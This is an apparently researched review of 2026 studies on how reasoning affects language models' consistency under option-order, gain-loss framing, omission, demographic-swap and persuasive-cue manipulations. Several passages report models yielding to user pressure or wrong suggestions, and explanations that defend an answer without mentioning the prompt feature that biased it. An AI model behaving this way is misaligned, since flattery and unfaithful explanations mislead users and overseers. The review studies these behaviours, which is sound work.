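Researchers usually deal with order effects by counterbalancing: they present each option first in half the prompts and pool the answers. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) show in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that the pooled answers can mislead. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas about conflicting values, such as candour against care, mostly in Korean. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" every time in both orders. Because "B" stood for a different option in each order, the pooled result was an even split, which a model with no preference would also produce.

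Opus therefore had perfect resample stability and the largest possible framing gap on that dilemma, but the pooled figure showed neither. Researchers who pool two formats also need to report each one separately.

Won and colleagues call an item position-locked when the most common answer letter is the same in both option orders. They measured this under access conditions that allowed progressively more reasoning.

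| Model | Original client | Direct API, no reasoning | Direct API, reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.00 | not available | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Thinking doesn't explain the first step in Opus's fall from 0.61 to 0.39 to 0.22, because reasoning was off for both of the first two figures. The client changed between them, from Anthropic's command-line tool to direct calls to the company's API. When Won and colleagues added a generic agent-style system prompt to the direct calls, Opus's choice probabilities moved by an average of 0.17, so the text a client adds can affect the results substantially.

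Only the second step turned reasoning on, and Opus used it on just 17.6% of draws and never on nine of the 18 dilemmas. The drop from 0.39 to 0.22 is a difference of only three dilemmas, from seven to four. Such small counts are hard to interpret because a model that picked letters at random would appear locked on about six of the 18 dilemmas. Opus's original count of 11 is clearly above that, but seven is not. Haiku reasoned on every draw in its last condition, and its count fell from two to one.

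DeepSeek changes the most, from a lock on every dilemma to a lock on four. Won and colleagues attribute the original result to a client that gave this reasoning model too small a reasoning budget. That is plausible, since the model returns nothing through the direct API without a reasoning budget. But the client and the reasoning changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

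Won and colleagues also varied the effort setting on its own, using the later Claude Opus 5 and English versions of the dilemmas. Across five levels and 3,600 draws, the share of answers with any reasoning rose from zero to 21.8%, but effort had no detectable effect on choices. The model's answers were about equally concentrated on one option at every level. At most one dilemma was locked at any level, so there was almost no lock for more effort to remove, and most answers involved no reasoning even at the highest level. The result is good evidence that raising the effort setting does little for a model that already tracks the content of the options, but it is not evidence of how more thinking would affect a locked model.

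Apparent locks can remain even when a model reasons on nearly every draw. In a separate batch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned on 98.8% of draws, but its majority answer was the same letter in both option orders on four of 18 dilemmas. Some or all of those four may be close questions on which the majorities matched by chance.

### Free-text answers

Since much of this instability comes from the answer code, Huang tested a format without one. Huang told the model to say in its own words what it would do in the dilemma, without answering yes, no or a letter. A second model, which did not judge the dilemma itself, then recorded which course of action the answer supported, or that the answer made no clear commitment.

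Transcription could introduce new errors, so Huang had judge models from two companies classify 23,035 answers from 21 of the configurations. Both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of the answers. Where both gave a classification, they agreed 99.3% of the time, and they never assigned an answer to opposite courses. Reversing the order of the options shown to the judges, or giving the options neutral labels, did not reverse any verdict. Huang also classified 120 answers, selected as difficult, without seeing the judges' labels, and agreed with one judge 88% of the time and with the other 78%. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether an answer committed to anything.

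The free-text verdicts also ranked the dilemmas much as the ratings did, with a median correlation of 0.87. Six models had free-text answers both without thinking and at a setting that produced some thinking. For all six, the correlation was higher at the top setting than without thinking, by between 0.03 and 0.12. With 18 dilemmas, the increase for any one model could be noise, but an increase in all six suggests that thinking brings a model's stated decisions slightly closer to its ratings.

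A correlation only compares rankings, though. If free text made a model favour the greater good a little more on every dilemma, the correlation would not change, but verdicts on the closest dilemmas could flip. Free text also does not change how the dilemma is worded, so a model that no longer has to choose between "yes" and "no" can still respond to whether the prompt describes lives saved or lives lost.

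## Gain and loss frames, paraphrases and demographic swaps

People tend to choose a sure outcome over a gamble when a health programme is described by the lives it saves, and the gamble when it is described by the lives lost. Language models that answer without thinking can show the same pattern. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models four such choices, about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each in gain and loss wording. Every model chose the safe option less often under loss wording. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its thinking turned off, to 79 in Llama 4 Maverick.

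Extra information did not shrink the gap in every model. Models could open up to four cards with details of the two options, such as cost and timing. With four cards, the gap was only 4 points in GPT-4.1, but in GPT-4o-mini it was 66, up from 60 without cards. Most of the details counted against the gamble, so they gave a model a reason to choose the safe option whatever the wording.

Reasoning models appear to resist gain and loss frames when the choice is about money. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models on pairs of monetary gambles. Conversational models were highly sensitive to the frame, and reasoning models were not. Differences in training may explain part of this gap, because the paired open models, such as the instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-30B, have different weights. A model can also calculate which gamble has the higher expected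 payoff, and the reasoning models mostly chose that one, but such a calculation is rarely possible in moral dilemmas.

Their measure also differs from the framing gap. It counts a model as consistent if the model reverses its choice between two gambles when gains become losses. That suits gambles whose payoffs change sign, but gaining $100 and losing $100 are different outcomes, not two descriptions of the same one. Someone who always takes the safer gamble among gains and the riskier one among losses, as people tend to do, would count as perfectly consistent.

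### Six biases and four thinking ceilings

Kraishan's study of thinking ceilings used vignettes about managerial decisions, not moral ones, with five for each of six biases:

- anchoring, a pull toward a number that the prompt happens to mention
- framing
- loss aversion
- escalation of commitment, or persisting with a course of action because of what one has already put into it
- availability, or judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind
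- confirmation bias

Each vignette has a control version and a treatment version, which adds a feature that should not affect the decision. Seven models answered each version ten times per setting, choosing from 7 or 11 numbered options. For models that allowed it, thinking was capped at 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.

The bias score for a vignette is

s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1),

where μ_T and μ_C are the average option numbers chosen in the treatment and control versions, and n is the number of options. The value of k is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means the model moved in the direction expected of people. For example, if an anchor raises the average answer from 5 to 7 on an 11-point scale, and people would also move upward, the score is 0.2. The size of the score, ignoring its sign, measures how much the irrelevant feature mattered.

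If thinking worked as a correction, that size would shrink as models used more tokens. The table shows the estimated change for each doubling of the tokens actually used.

| Model | Tokens used (range of averages) | Change in size of bias | Change in signed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 to 805 | +0.003 (p = .259) | −0.006 (p = .018) |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 to 225 | +0.008 (p = .018) | −0.010 (p = .010) |
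| DeepSeek-R1 | 707 to 2,807 | +0.003 (p = .958) | −0.018 (p = .776) |
| Qwen3, thinking version | 534 to 3,440 | −0.066 (p = .213) | +0.093 (p = .075) |

Bias did not reliably shrink in any model. The estimates for R1 and Qwen3 are too imprecise to rule out a substantial change in either direction. Claude's estimate is much more precise and comes from the clearest contrast in thinking.

With more thinking, the signed scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 drifted slightly further from the human direction. Going from no thinking to each model's typical amount lowers the score by about 0.05 for Claude and 0.07 for GPT-5.1, or about half to three-quarters of a step on an 11-point scale. A lower signed average could come from weaker anchoring, which would be an improvement, or from stronger movement against the human direction on the other biases. The second explanation fits GPT-5.1 better because the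 size of its bias also grew. No single bias had a reliable trend.

Framing shifted the answers of all seven models in the opposite direction to people's, with an average score of −0.336 (95% interval −0.403 to −0.245), or about a third of the scale. Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction, at +0.163. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have pushed newer models past neutrality and into the opposite bias.

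The reversal conflicts with the large human-like gaps that Chandramouli and Gernand found. Thinking can't explain the conflict, because Kraishan's models reversed without it too. The questions seem a more likely cause than the age of the models, since both studies included a Qwen3 model without thinking. All of Kraishan's models answered the same five framing vignettes, so a peculiarity in those vignettes, or in how the benchmark codes their direction, could have affected them all.

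### Restating the numbers

A more targeted remedy is to make the model restate the relevant facts. On the anchoring vignettes, Kraishan added an instruction to repeat every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five vignettes, but the average drop was only 0.015, about a tenth of the usual anchoring effect, and narrowly missed significance (p = .057). Anchoring increased in DeepSeek-V3. Kraishan points out that more thinking did not reduce anchoring, but five vignettes are too few to establish either result.

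Restating probabilities had a much larger effect in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026). The study used 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, careers and law, and gave the odds either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of failure. Seven models could recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. Nearly all of these changes were into or out of "uncertain", and only 0.6% of cases went from "yes" to "no" or the reverse. Two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were close to the average, at 33.4% and 32.6%. The study did not vary reasoning, so these two models might have changed their recommendations more often without it, but reasoning clearly did not remove the effect.

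When Zhang and colleagues added a step that puts the probability in a standard form, changes in three models fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. This probably worked better than restating an anchor because it removes the difference between the two prompts, whereas restating an anchor leaves the misleading number in the context.

### A preference for doing nothing

A model may answer "no" to a proposed action because of the action's outcome or because of a tendency to favour inaction. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by reversing what happens if the agent does nothing. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend who knows how to euthanise it is standing by. In the action frame, the friend waits for the driver's approval, and the question is whether to give it. In the omission frame, the friend will euthanise the deer unless stopped, and the question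 is whether to stop the friend.

A consistent model that favours euthanasia answers "yes" and then "no", and one that opposes it answers "no" and then "yes". Two "no" answers count as omission bias, because the model accepts whichever outcome happens by default. Two "yes" answers count as action bias.

This design controls for the model's view of euthanasia but not for a preference for the word "no". Inaction is always the "no" answer, so the word bias that Huang and Cheung and colleagues found would look like omission bias here. Adding a question in which "yes" means inaction, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would distinguish the two biases.

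To find dilemmas with real moral conflict, Lee and colleagues had a model answer 657 dilemma pairs from each of five philosophical positions, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. They kept the 218 pairs on which at least two positions consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Eight models then answered these pairs without adopting a position. Omission bias averaged 30% on the selected pairs and about 12% on a sample of the rejected ones, so the figures below describe unusually contested cases.

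The team compared direct yes/no answers with four prompts that asked for some reasoning. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Prompt | Inaction in both frames | Action in both frames | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| Consider the opposite | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Imagine the reversed default | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |
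| State a moral principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |

Thinking step by step reduced omission bias in every model and more than halved the average. But action bias more than doubled, so the share of dilemmas on which the frame changed the preferred outcome fell only from 36% to 28%. The share with consistent answers therefore rose from 64% to 72%. If the prompt had only made answers more random, that share would have moved toward 50%, so the rise reflects some real improvement. However, Llama-3.1-70B became less consistent, falling from 84% to 75%.

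Asking models to consider the opposite lowered consistency in seven of the eight models. Each model gave a tentative answer, then the strongest case against it in one sentence, then a final answer. In Gemma-3-12B, omission bias rose from 55% to 81%. Lee and colleagues suggest that an uncertain model answers "no" first and then justifies that answer. They add that step-by-step reasoning helps because models often state a moral principle before giving an answer.

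Their own check of the reasoning only partly supports this explanation. They examined 517 cases in which a model showed omission bias when answering directly and then thought step by step. Of these, 270 became consistent, 174 kept the omission bias and 73 switched to action bias. Language about principles or duties appeared in 61% of the cases that became consistent and 45% of those that kept the bias, but also in 62% of those that switched to action bias. The two prompts also differ in how much reasoning they allow, because the one that asks the model to consider the opposite calls for only one sentence of argument. A prompt that asked for a tentative answer and then reasoning of any length would show whether committing early is what makes the answers worse.

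### Moral verdicts with thinking on and off

Lee and colleagues prompted models to reason in their visible answers, while Madur used built-in thinking on 100 scenarios, from trolley problems to current disputes such as predictive policing. With thinking, the majority verdict changed on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5.

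The models' stated ethical framework changed more often than their verdicts. Each answer included a label such as "utilitarian" or "deontological", and the most common label changed on 9% of scenarios for Claude and up to 19% for DeepSeek. Madur concludes that reasoning changes the label for the rationale more often than it changes the verdict. But some of the extra changes are probably noise, because the labels also varied more across identical calls. Three identical calls gave differing labels on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode, compared with 0 to 7 for verdicts. The models also gave the label after the verdict, so it may describe a decision already made.

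Madur also tested whether thinking makes different models agree more. Across all 100 scenarios, it made almost no difference. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it. On 21 scenarios where at least one model had dissented without thinking, alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the 95% interval for the increase (−0.05 to 0.36) includes zero. Another test, which counted agreeing pairs of models on each scenario, gave p = .026, but Madur notes that this would not be significant after correcting for the roughly 20 comparisons in the study.

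Even that modest rise probably overstates the effect of thinking. Madur chose the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed on them without thinking. With three answers per model, some of those disagreements would have arisen by chance and would disappear in a second run, with or without thinking. The models agreed on the other 79 scenarios without thinking, so agreement there could only stay the same or fall. It fell on four, where Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.5 each dissented once. Using one set of runs without thinking to choose the disputed scenarios and another to measure baseline agreement would remove this problem.

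### Paraphrases and changes of narrator

Madur included ten scenarios in two wordings each. Every model gave the same verdict to both wordings on nine or ten of them, with thinking on or off. Qwen3.5 scored ten in both modes, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored nine in both. Claude and DeepSeek fell from ten to nine with thinking. A difference of one pair is too small to show that thinking made verdicts less consistent, and scores this high left almost no room for improvement.

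A model's verdicts can be stable under one kind of paraphrase but not another. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, to 2,939 Reddit posts about everyday conflicts. These edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts from four conventional models, within the 4% to 13% rate at which the same models disagreed with themselves. Retelling the conflict in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual phrases, flipped 24.3%. The researchers acknowledge that changing the narrator can subtly change how responsible or how close the people seem, so some of those flips may be reasonable.

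When the same four models had to write an explanation before giving a verdict, instead of giving the verdict first, 22.8% of their verdicts on 100 unedited posts also changed, though their self-disagreement rate was only about 8%. This comparison keeps the weights fixed and shows that an explanation can change a verdict, but it doesn't show whether the new verdict depends less on who tells the story.

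Four reasoning models had an overall flip rate of 19.4% on a sample of 1,200 texts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compare this with 22% to 28% for the conventional models under changes of prompt structure, and conclude that deliberation doesn't remove the instability. That seems right, but the models differ in their weights, so the small advantage could come from training. The sample's flip rate also can't be compared directly with the rates for the full collection, because the sample had equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories and so a larger share of the fragile "no one at fault" and "everyone at fault" cases.

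### Changing who the person is

The best-known result in Madur's study is that thinking made verdicts more consistent across demographic swaps in three models, but each model improved on only one or two scenarios. Ten scenarios each came in three versions that varied a characteristic such as nationality, religion or income, and inconsistency is the share of these triplets in which at least one version received a different verdict. With thinking, inconsistency fell from 0.30 to 0.10 in DeepSeek (two triplets) and from 0.20 to 0.10 in GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 (one triplet each), while Claude and Gemini stayed at 0.10.

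Some inconsistency may also be justified. One triplet about stealing food describes an unemployed parent whose children have not eaten for two days, a working-class parent whose paycheck is delayed, and a middle-class professional who simply doesn't pay. With thinking off, DeepSeek permitted the first two thefts but not the third. This counts as demographic inconsistency under the measure, but the three people differ in need as well as class, and need is a good reason for a different verdict.

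A far larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) turned records into pairs of short profiles that differed only in the person's sex or race. Three open-weight models predicted whether the person earned over $50,000, would reoffend within two years or would default on a credit card, which are factual predictions rather than moral verdicts. Thinking raised the share of pairs with different predictions from 1.7% to 8.6%, with an increase in all nine combinations of model and task. Of the 41,404 pairs, thinking removed a difference in 620 and introduced one in 3,508.

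The ratio of new disagreements to resolved ones is less informative than it looks, because few pairs disagreed without thinking. With thinking on, the predictions differed in 9.9% of the pairs that had disagreed without it and 8.6% of those that had agreed, so disagreement without thinking barely predicted disagreement with thinking.

It is unclear how much of the increase is a response to sex or race. Pan and colleagues argue that greedy decoding rules out sampling noise. It makes each answer repeatable, but a single changed word can still send a long trace down a different path, much as a rounding difference can. If thinking led to "yes" on 95.5% of paths for both versions of a profile, two unrelated paths would disagree 2 × 0.955 × 0.045 = 8.6% of the time, even if sex and race had no influence. Swapping an irrelevant word in the same profiles, or sampling each version many times, would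 show how much of the increase comes from these path differences.

On the income task, the new disagreements split almost evenly between the sexes in all three models, as they would if the reasoning paths diverged by chance. On the reoffending task, QwQ-32B predicted reoffending only for the non-white version in 269 pairs and only for the white version in 82. Chance would not produce such a lopsided split, so race affected that model's predictions.

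Pan and colleagues also interrupted the traces at ten points and recorded the provisional answer at each. In pairs where thinking led to different answers for the two versions, the average difference in the probability of "yes" grew from 0.024 without thinking to 0.835 at the end. This shows that each trace ended in a confident answer, but 0.835 doesn't measure the framing gap, because each probability depends on the particular trace before it. Over many traces, the two versions could still have similar average probabilities of "yes".

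### Questions, amounts of thinking and scores

These experiments disagree partly because they measure different things.

| Study | Questions | Comparison | Answers per version | Outcome scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 30 managerial vignettes | several thinking ceilings | 10 | average shift on a scale |
| Madur | 100 moral scenarios | thinking off and on | 3 | majority verdict |
| Lee and colleagues | 218 contested moral dilemmas | direct answers and prompted reasoning | 1 | pair of yes/no answers |
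| Pan and colleagues | 41,404 pairs of profiles | thinking off and on | 1 | yes/no prediction |

How much reasoning can improve consistency depends on the questions chosen. Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which answers depended on the frame 36% of the time, so reasoning had plenty of inconsistency to remove, while Madur's paraphrase pairs had almost none. The content of the questions may matter too. A model can apply a principle such as preventing suffering to both frames of the deer dilemma, but it has no comparable principle to apply to a managerial estimate that includes an irrelevant number.

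The amount of thinking can explain at most some of these results. If most of the benefit comes from the first few sentences of reasoning, a comparison between no reasoning and some reasoning would detect it, but a comparison between long and slightly longer traces would miss it. That could explain the flat results in R1 and Qwen3, but not the result for Claude Haiku, which was no less biased with several hundred tokens of thinking than with none. Madur's results for Claude Sonnet involve too little thinking to test this explanation.

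Scoring affects the results. An average over ten answers on an 11-point scale can reveal a small shift, but a majority verdict hides any change that doesn't cross 50%. More answer categories produce more flips. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used five categories, and 42% of the flips caused by their edits didn't change whether the narrator was blamed. When a study collects only one answer per version, as in the last two rows of the table, its results mix framing effects with ordinary variation between runs.

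None of these experiments varies how long a reasoning model thinks about a moral dilemma worded in terms of gains and losses. Lee and colleagues' dilemmas would suit a related test of action and omission frames. A researcher could give both frames to one reasoning model at several effort levels, sample each at least 20 times, and record the tokens used. Adding versions in which "yes" means inaction would show whether more reasoning weakens the preference for inaction or only the preference for saying "no".

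## Persuasive cues and biased examples in the prompt

Neutral rewordings don't change a question's content, but users often add to it, for example by saying what they would prefer or what their friends think. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured the effect of adding one such sentence to their 2,939 Reddit posts. In some versions, the narrator expressed guilt, admitted to having behaved this way before, or reported that others disapproved. In others, the narrator claimed to be in the right, reported support, or said the other person always acted like this.

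These sentences flipped 10.8% of the four conventional models' verdicts, compared with 7.5% for trivial edits. Both rates are within the range of the models' disagreement with themselves, so ordinary variation probably accounts for much of the 10.8%. The direction of the changes is better evidence of an effect. Reported disapproval moved verdicts toward blaming the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Self-justification backfired, raising the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 points. One narrator had questioned a girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea despite her anxiety. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced the narrator's closing question, three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator.

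Models flipped their verdicts most often on posts where their repeated answers already varied, much as persuasion more often overturned judgments from unstable reasoning trajectories. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not vary how long any model thought, so their results can't show whether thinking makes a model harder to persuade.

### Matched cues in opposite directions

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested five model families with reasoning off and on. Each model chose between options A and B in three versions of a prompt, with no cue, a cue toward A, and the matching cue toward B.

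The researchers used three sets of questions. In the first, a triage task, the model chose which of two groups to save from death. Each group had one to ten people, and the groups differed in age, wealth, gender, handedness or nationality. The second set came from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. One item describes a grandson and grandmother trying to book a cab, then asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't reveal the answer, and the researchers removed the "unknown" option, so models had to guess. The third set contained 358 everyday conflicts from DailyDilemmas. In this set, the cues favoured a value such as honesty or courage instead of naming an option.

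Six of the seven cues were single sentences. In the user-preference cue, the user wrote "I personally would prefer to save" one of the groups. In the emotional appeal, the user said that favouring the group would make them really happy. Others cited a survey, something the user had heard somewhere, or what a "helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would do. The role-play cue told the model that it belonged to one of the groups. The seventh was a set of three biased examples, earlier questions whose answers all favoured the same group. In the triage task, that group was also the smaller one each time.

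Steerability measures how far a cue moves the choice in its intended direction:

steerability toward A = ln(odds of A with the cue toward A) − ln(odds of A with no cue).

The odds of A are the share of answers that choose A divided by the share that choose B. Negative steerability means the cue backfired. For example, GPT-5.2 with reasoning chose to save the young over the old 58% of the time without a cue. When the user preferred saving the young, this rose to 84%, so steerability toward the young was ln(0.84/0.16) − ln(0.58/0.42), or about 1.3. When the user preferred saving the old, the model still moved toward the young, choosing them 71% of the time, so steerability toward the old was ln(0.29/0.71) − ln(0.42/0.58), or about −0.6. In a test with only the first cue, the model would have seemed to follow the user's preference.

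| Questions | Average shift from a cue | Average change when rerun without a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 15.0 points | 1.1 points |
| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points |

The shifts are averages over all the cues and models, with reasoning off and on. The team reran the triage and BBQ tests only with reasoning off, but each condition pooled hundreds of answers, so sampling noise with reasoning on is unlikely to approach 15 points. Some single cues had far larger effects. On one set of BBQ questions about age, DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning chose one group 47% of the time with no cue, and 2% or 95% of the time depending on which group a "helpful and thoughtful" assistant would supposedly favour.

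These averages can't be compared directly with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's flip rates, but Blandfort and colleagues also counted how often the majority choice changed on DailyDilemmas. It changed 14.3% of the time, not far above 10.8%. The model switched 24.7% of the time when the cue supported the option it had not initially chosen, and 3.8% of the time when the cue supported its initial choice.

### How reasoning changed the effect of each cue

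Reasoning weakened some cues and greatly strengthened the biased examples. The table shows the change in average steerability, ignoring sign, when reasoning was on.

| Type of cue | Triage | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| User preference, emotional appeal, role-play | −65% on average | −5% to −26% |
| Survey, hearsay, the helpful assistant | weaker | stronger |
| Three biased examples | +223% | +251% |

In their abstract, Blandfort and colleagues say that reasoning weakens social-pressure cues, such as user preferences and emotional appeals, across benchmarks. Their detailed results support this for triage and, less strongly, for BBQ, but on DailyDilemmas reasoning did not clearly reduce average steerability. User preferences and emotional appeals were the strongest cues on DailyDilemmas. The examples had less effect there than on triage, probably because the option texts don't name the values, which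 makes it hard for a model to infer a pattern from three examples.

Individual models also depart from the averages. In the triage task, reasoning increased GPT-5.2's steerability through role-play from 0.18 to 0.48, but through examples only from 0.40 to 0.57. In a follow-up on age, gender and wealth, reasoning cut the effect of user preferences on DeepSeek from 2.39 to 0.76, but the effect of emotional appeals only from 2.97 to 2.59.

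The next table gives each model's overall sensitivity with reasoning off and then on.

| Model | Triage steerability | Triage shift in points | BBQ steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.42 → 1.46 | 22 → 22 | 1.00 → 1.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.40 → 0.34 | 7 → 7 | 0.48 → 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.22 → 0.85 | 16 → 12 | 0.35 → no result |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.56 → 1.11 | 18 → 18 | 0.86 → 1.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.88 → 0.57 | 16 → 12 | 0.89 → 0.71 |

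With reasoning, steerability fell in four of five models on triage and rose in three of four on BBQ. Two of the pairs do not isolate the effect of reasoning. Llama has no built-in reasoning, so it was prompted to think step by step, and Qwen's thinking version has different weights.

Steerability fell on triage partly because it is measured in log-odds. In percentage points, only Grok and Llama became less sensitive to the cues. Log-odds give more weight to shifts near 0% or 100%, so a move from 50% to 65% counts as 0.62, while a move from 80% to 95% counts as 1.56. Before any cue, models chose their preferred group 67% of the time without reasoning and 55% with it, so the same shift in percentage points produced a lower steerability score with reasoning.

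Models can also follow a simple rule in the triage task, which is to save more people. They chose the larger group 97% of the time with reasoning and 82% without it. If a model always saved the larger group and followed the cue only in ties, which make up one in ten pairings, a cue could raise a group's share only from 50% to 55%, a steerability of 0.2. Reasoning may therefore have weakened the effect of social pressure on triage mainly by making models apply this rule more consistently. BBQ's scenes have no comparable rule, and social pressure lost much less of its effect there.

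Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, also found that reasoning usually reduces yielding. They compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in six models, using 3,096 questions with a right answer and 3,076 without one, including 1,360 from DailyDilemmas. The prompt attributed a suggested answer either to the user or to a Stanford professor. Models yielded more to the professor, and more on questions without a right answer. On some questions, however, models yielded only when they reasoned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception to the general trend. On questions it had answered correctly without a cue, it adopted the user's wrong suggestion 8.1% of the time when answering directly and 17.2% after reasoning.

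The suggestion always differed from the model's original answer, so on a two-option dilemma any change of answer counted as yielding, even if the model changed it for another reason. A matching cue toward the original answer would have helped to separate yielding from other changes.

### Pressure and patterns in the traces

Blandfort and colleagues conclude from the reasoning traces that models discount social pressure on principle but treat examples as evidence of the task's hidden rule. When the examples favoured right-handed people, Grok identified the pattern and searched for a reason why right-handedness might matter more. DeepSeek inferred from another set that the task prioritised the rich. Models sometimes inferred the wrong rule. Given examples that favoured one gender, a model might conclude that it should pick whichever option saved fewer people, a rule that fitted the examples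 equally well.

Models did not always discount pressure, though. In one trace, DeepSeek wrote that saving six people is normally better than saving five, but that "the user's happiness is a factor". That fits the small change in DeepSeek's response to emotional appeals. In other traces, models overcorrected. One saved nine Nigerians instead of ten Americans to avoid seeming nationalistic. Even so, in the four families with a reasoning setting, backfires fell from 24% of the statistically significant effects on triage without reasoning to 9% with it.

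The traces are only suggestive evidence of how the cues work. When the model rejected the cue in its trace, the median effect was zero, but some cues had strong effects even though the trace never mentioned them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Turpin et al. in which reordering the options in the prompt biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 toward one answer. The models defended that answer in their explanations without mentioning the reordering. A more direct test of the hidden-rule explanation would be to tell the model that the example answers were chosen at random, then check whether their effect disappears.

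Reasoning doesn't always strengthen the effect of examples. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning made models worse at learning from examples on some tasks, apparently because the reasoning text separates the examples from the answer. Performance improved substantially when that text came before the examples. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), four or five misleading examples made little difference to models that reasoned step by step, but forty nearly halved their accuracy on two tasks. Three examples may have had such a large effect on BBQ because the model didn't already know an answer that the examples had to override.

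Missing answers make the figures for biased examples less certain. With reasoning on, Qwen gave no valid answer in 61.3% of cases when the examples favoured the rich and in 14.6% when they favoured the poor. The team attributes most invalid answers to refusals. It calculated preferences from only the valid answers, so Qwen's results come from an unrepresentative subset of its runs.

### When a cue deserves weight

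Unlike a neutral rewording, a cue sometimes gives a model a reason to change its verdict. In one of the DailyDilemmas, an injured footballer must decide whether to risk further injury in an important match, and the cue is that the user would prefer the option that prioritises courage. If the user is the footballer, that preference is relevant because the user's own health is at risk. By contrast, a user's preference for saving rich people first gives the model no reason to choose that option.

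Steerability can be read as the weight a model gives to a cue. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a conclusion by a likelihood ratio, and steerability is the logarithm of the same kind of multiplier. A steerability of 1.5 multiplies the odds by about 4.5, which would be the right response to a cue 4.5 times as likely to appear when the option is correct as when it is not. The comparison is loose, because the share of runs in which a model chooses an option is not a degree of belief. But it shows why steerability should be zero only for cues that carry no information, and why a backfire makes sense only if the model has reason to treat the cue as evidence against the option.

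Blandfort and colleagues tested cues that carried no relevant information, such as a survey finding that one group listens to more jazz than the other. Without reasoning, the jazz survey had a larger effect on Llama (2.94) than a survey about which group to save (1.63). With step-by-step reasoning, the effect of the jazz survey fell almost to zero (to 0.09), while the effect of the relevant survey fell by about half (to 0.83). Across the three models tested this way, reasoning usually widened the gap between the effects of relevant and irrelevant cues.

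The sentences van Nuenen and Sachdeva added are harder to classify. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" gives the model information about the narrator's conduct, while "I feel like I messed up here" mostly adds tone. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a reasonable response to new evidence from susceptibility to rhetoric.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, argue for distinguishing constructive revision from capitulation, and show that models move a smaller share of the way toward views that are further from their own. They gave eight models arguments about 78 moral dilemmas, with answers on a seven-point scale. When an argument supported a position within two points of the model's own, the model closed 30% to 50% of the gap. When the position was four or more points away, it closed 7% to 24%. Differences in the arguments' rated persuasiveness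 did not explain the pattern. Giving less weight to distant views protects a model from extreme requests, but also makes it slow to correct a verdict that is badly wrong.

### Low effort and maximum effort

Blandfort and colleagues compared only reasoning turned off and reasoning at low effort, so their results don't show whether the extra influence of biased examples would grow, level off or reverse with longer thinking. If GPT-5.2 often skipped thinking at low effort, as several models did in Huang's experiments, that would help explain why reasoning changed its results so little.

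*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning and at maximum reasoning effort. After each model's first answer, a scripted user pushed for a different answer or a particular choice over three turns. On hard logic puzzles, Sonnet gave in 19.2% of the time and Luna 12.5% without reasoning, and neither gave in at maximum effort. Luna's first answers were correct 98.1% of the time at maximum effort, up from 24.4% without reasoning, so the user was usually pushing against a correct answer.

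Personal choices have no such answer, and the two models diverged on them. Across 25 choices related to mental health, Sonnet 5 endorsed what the user wanted in 44.2% of conversations without reasoning and 25.2% at maximum effort. Luna's rate hardly changed, going from 91.0% to 89.6%. Yang and colleagues pressed for only one side of each choice, so the fall in Sonnet 5's rate could mean that longer reasoning made it less deferential or more critical of those particular choices.

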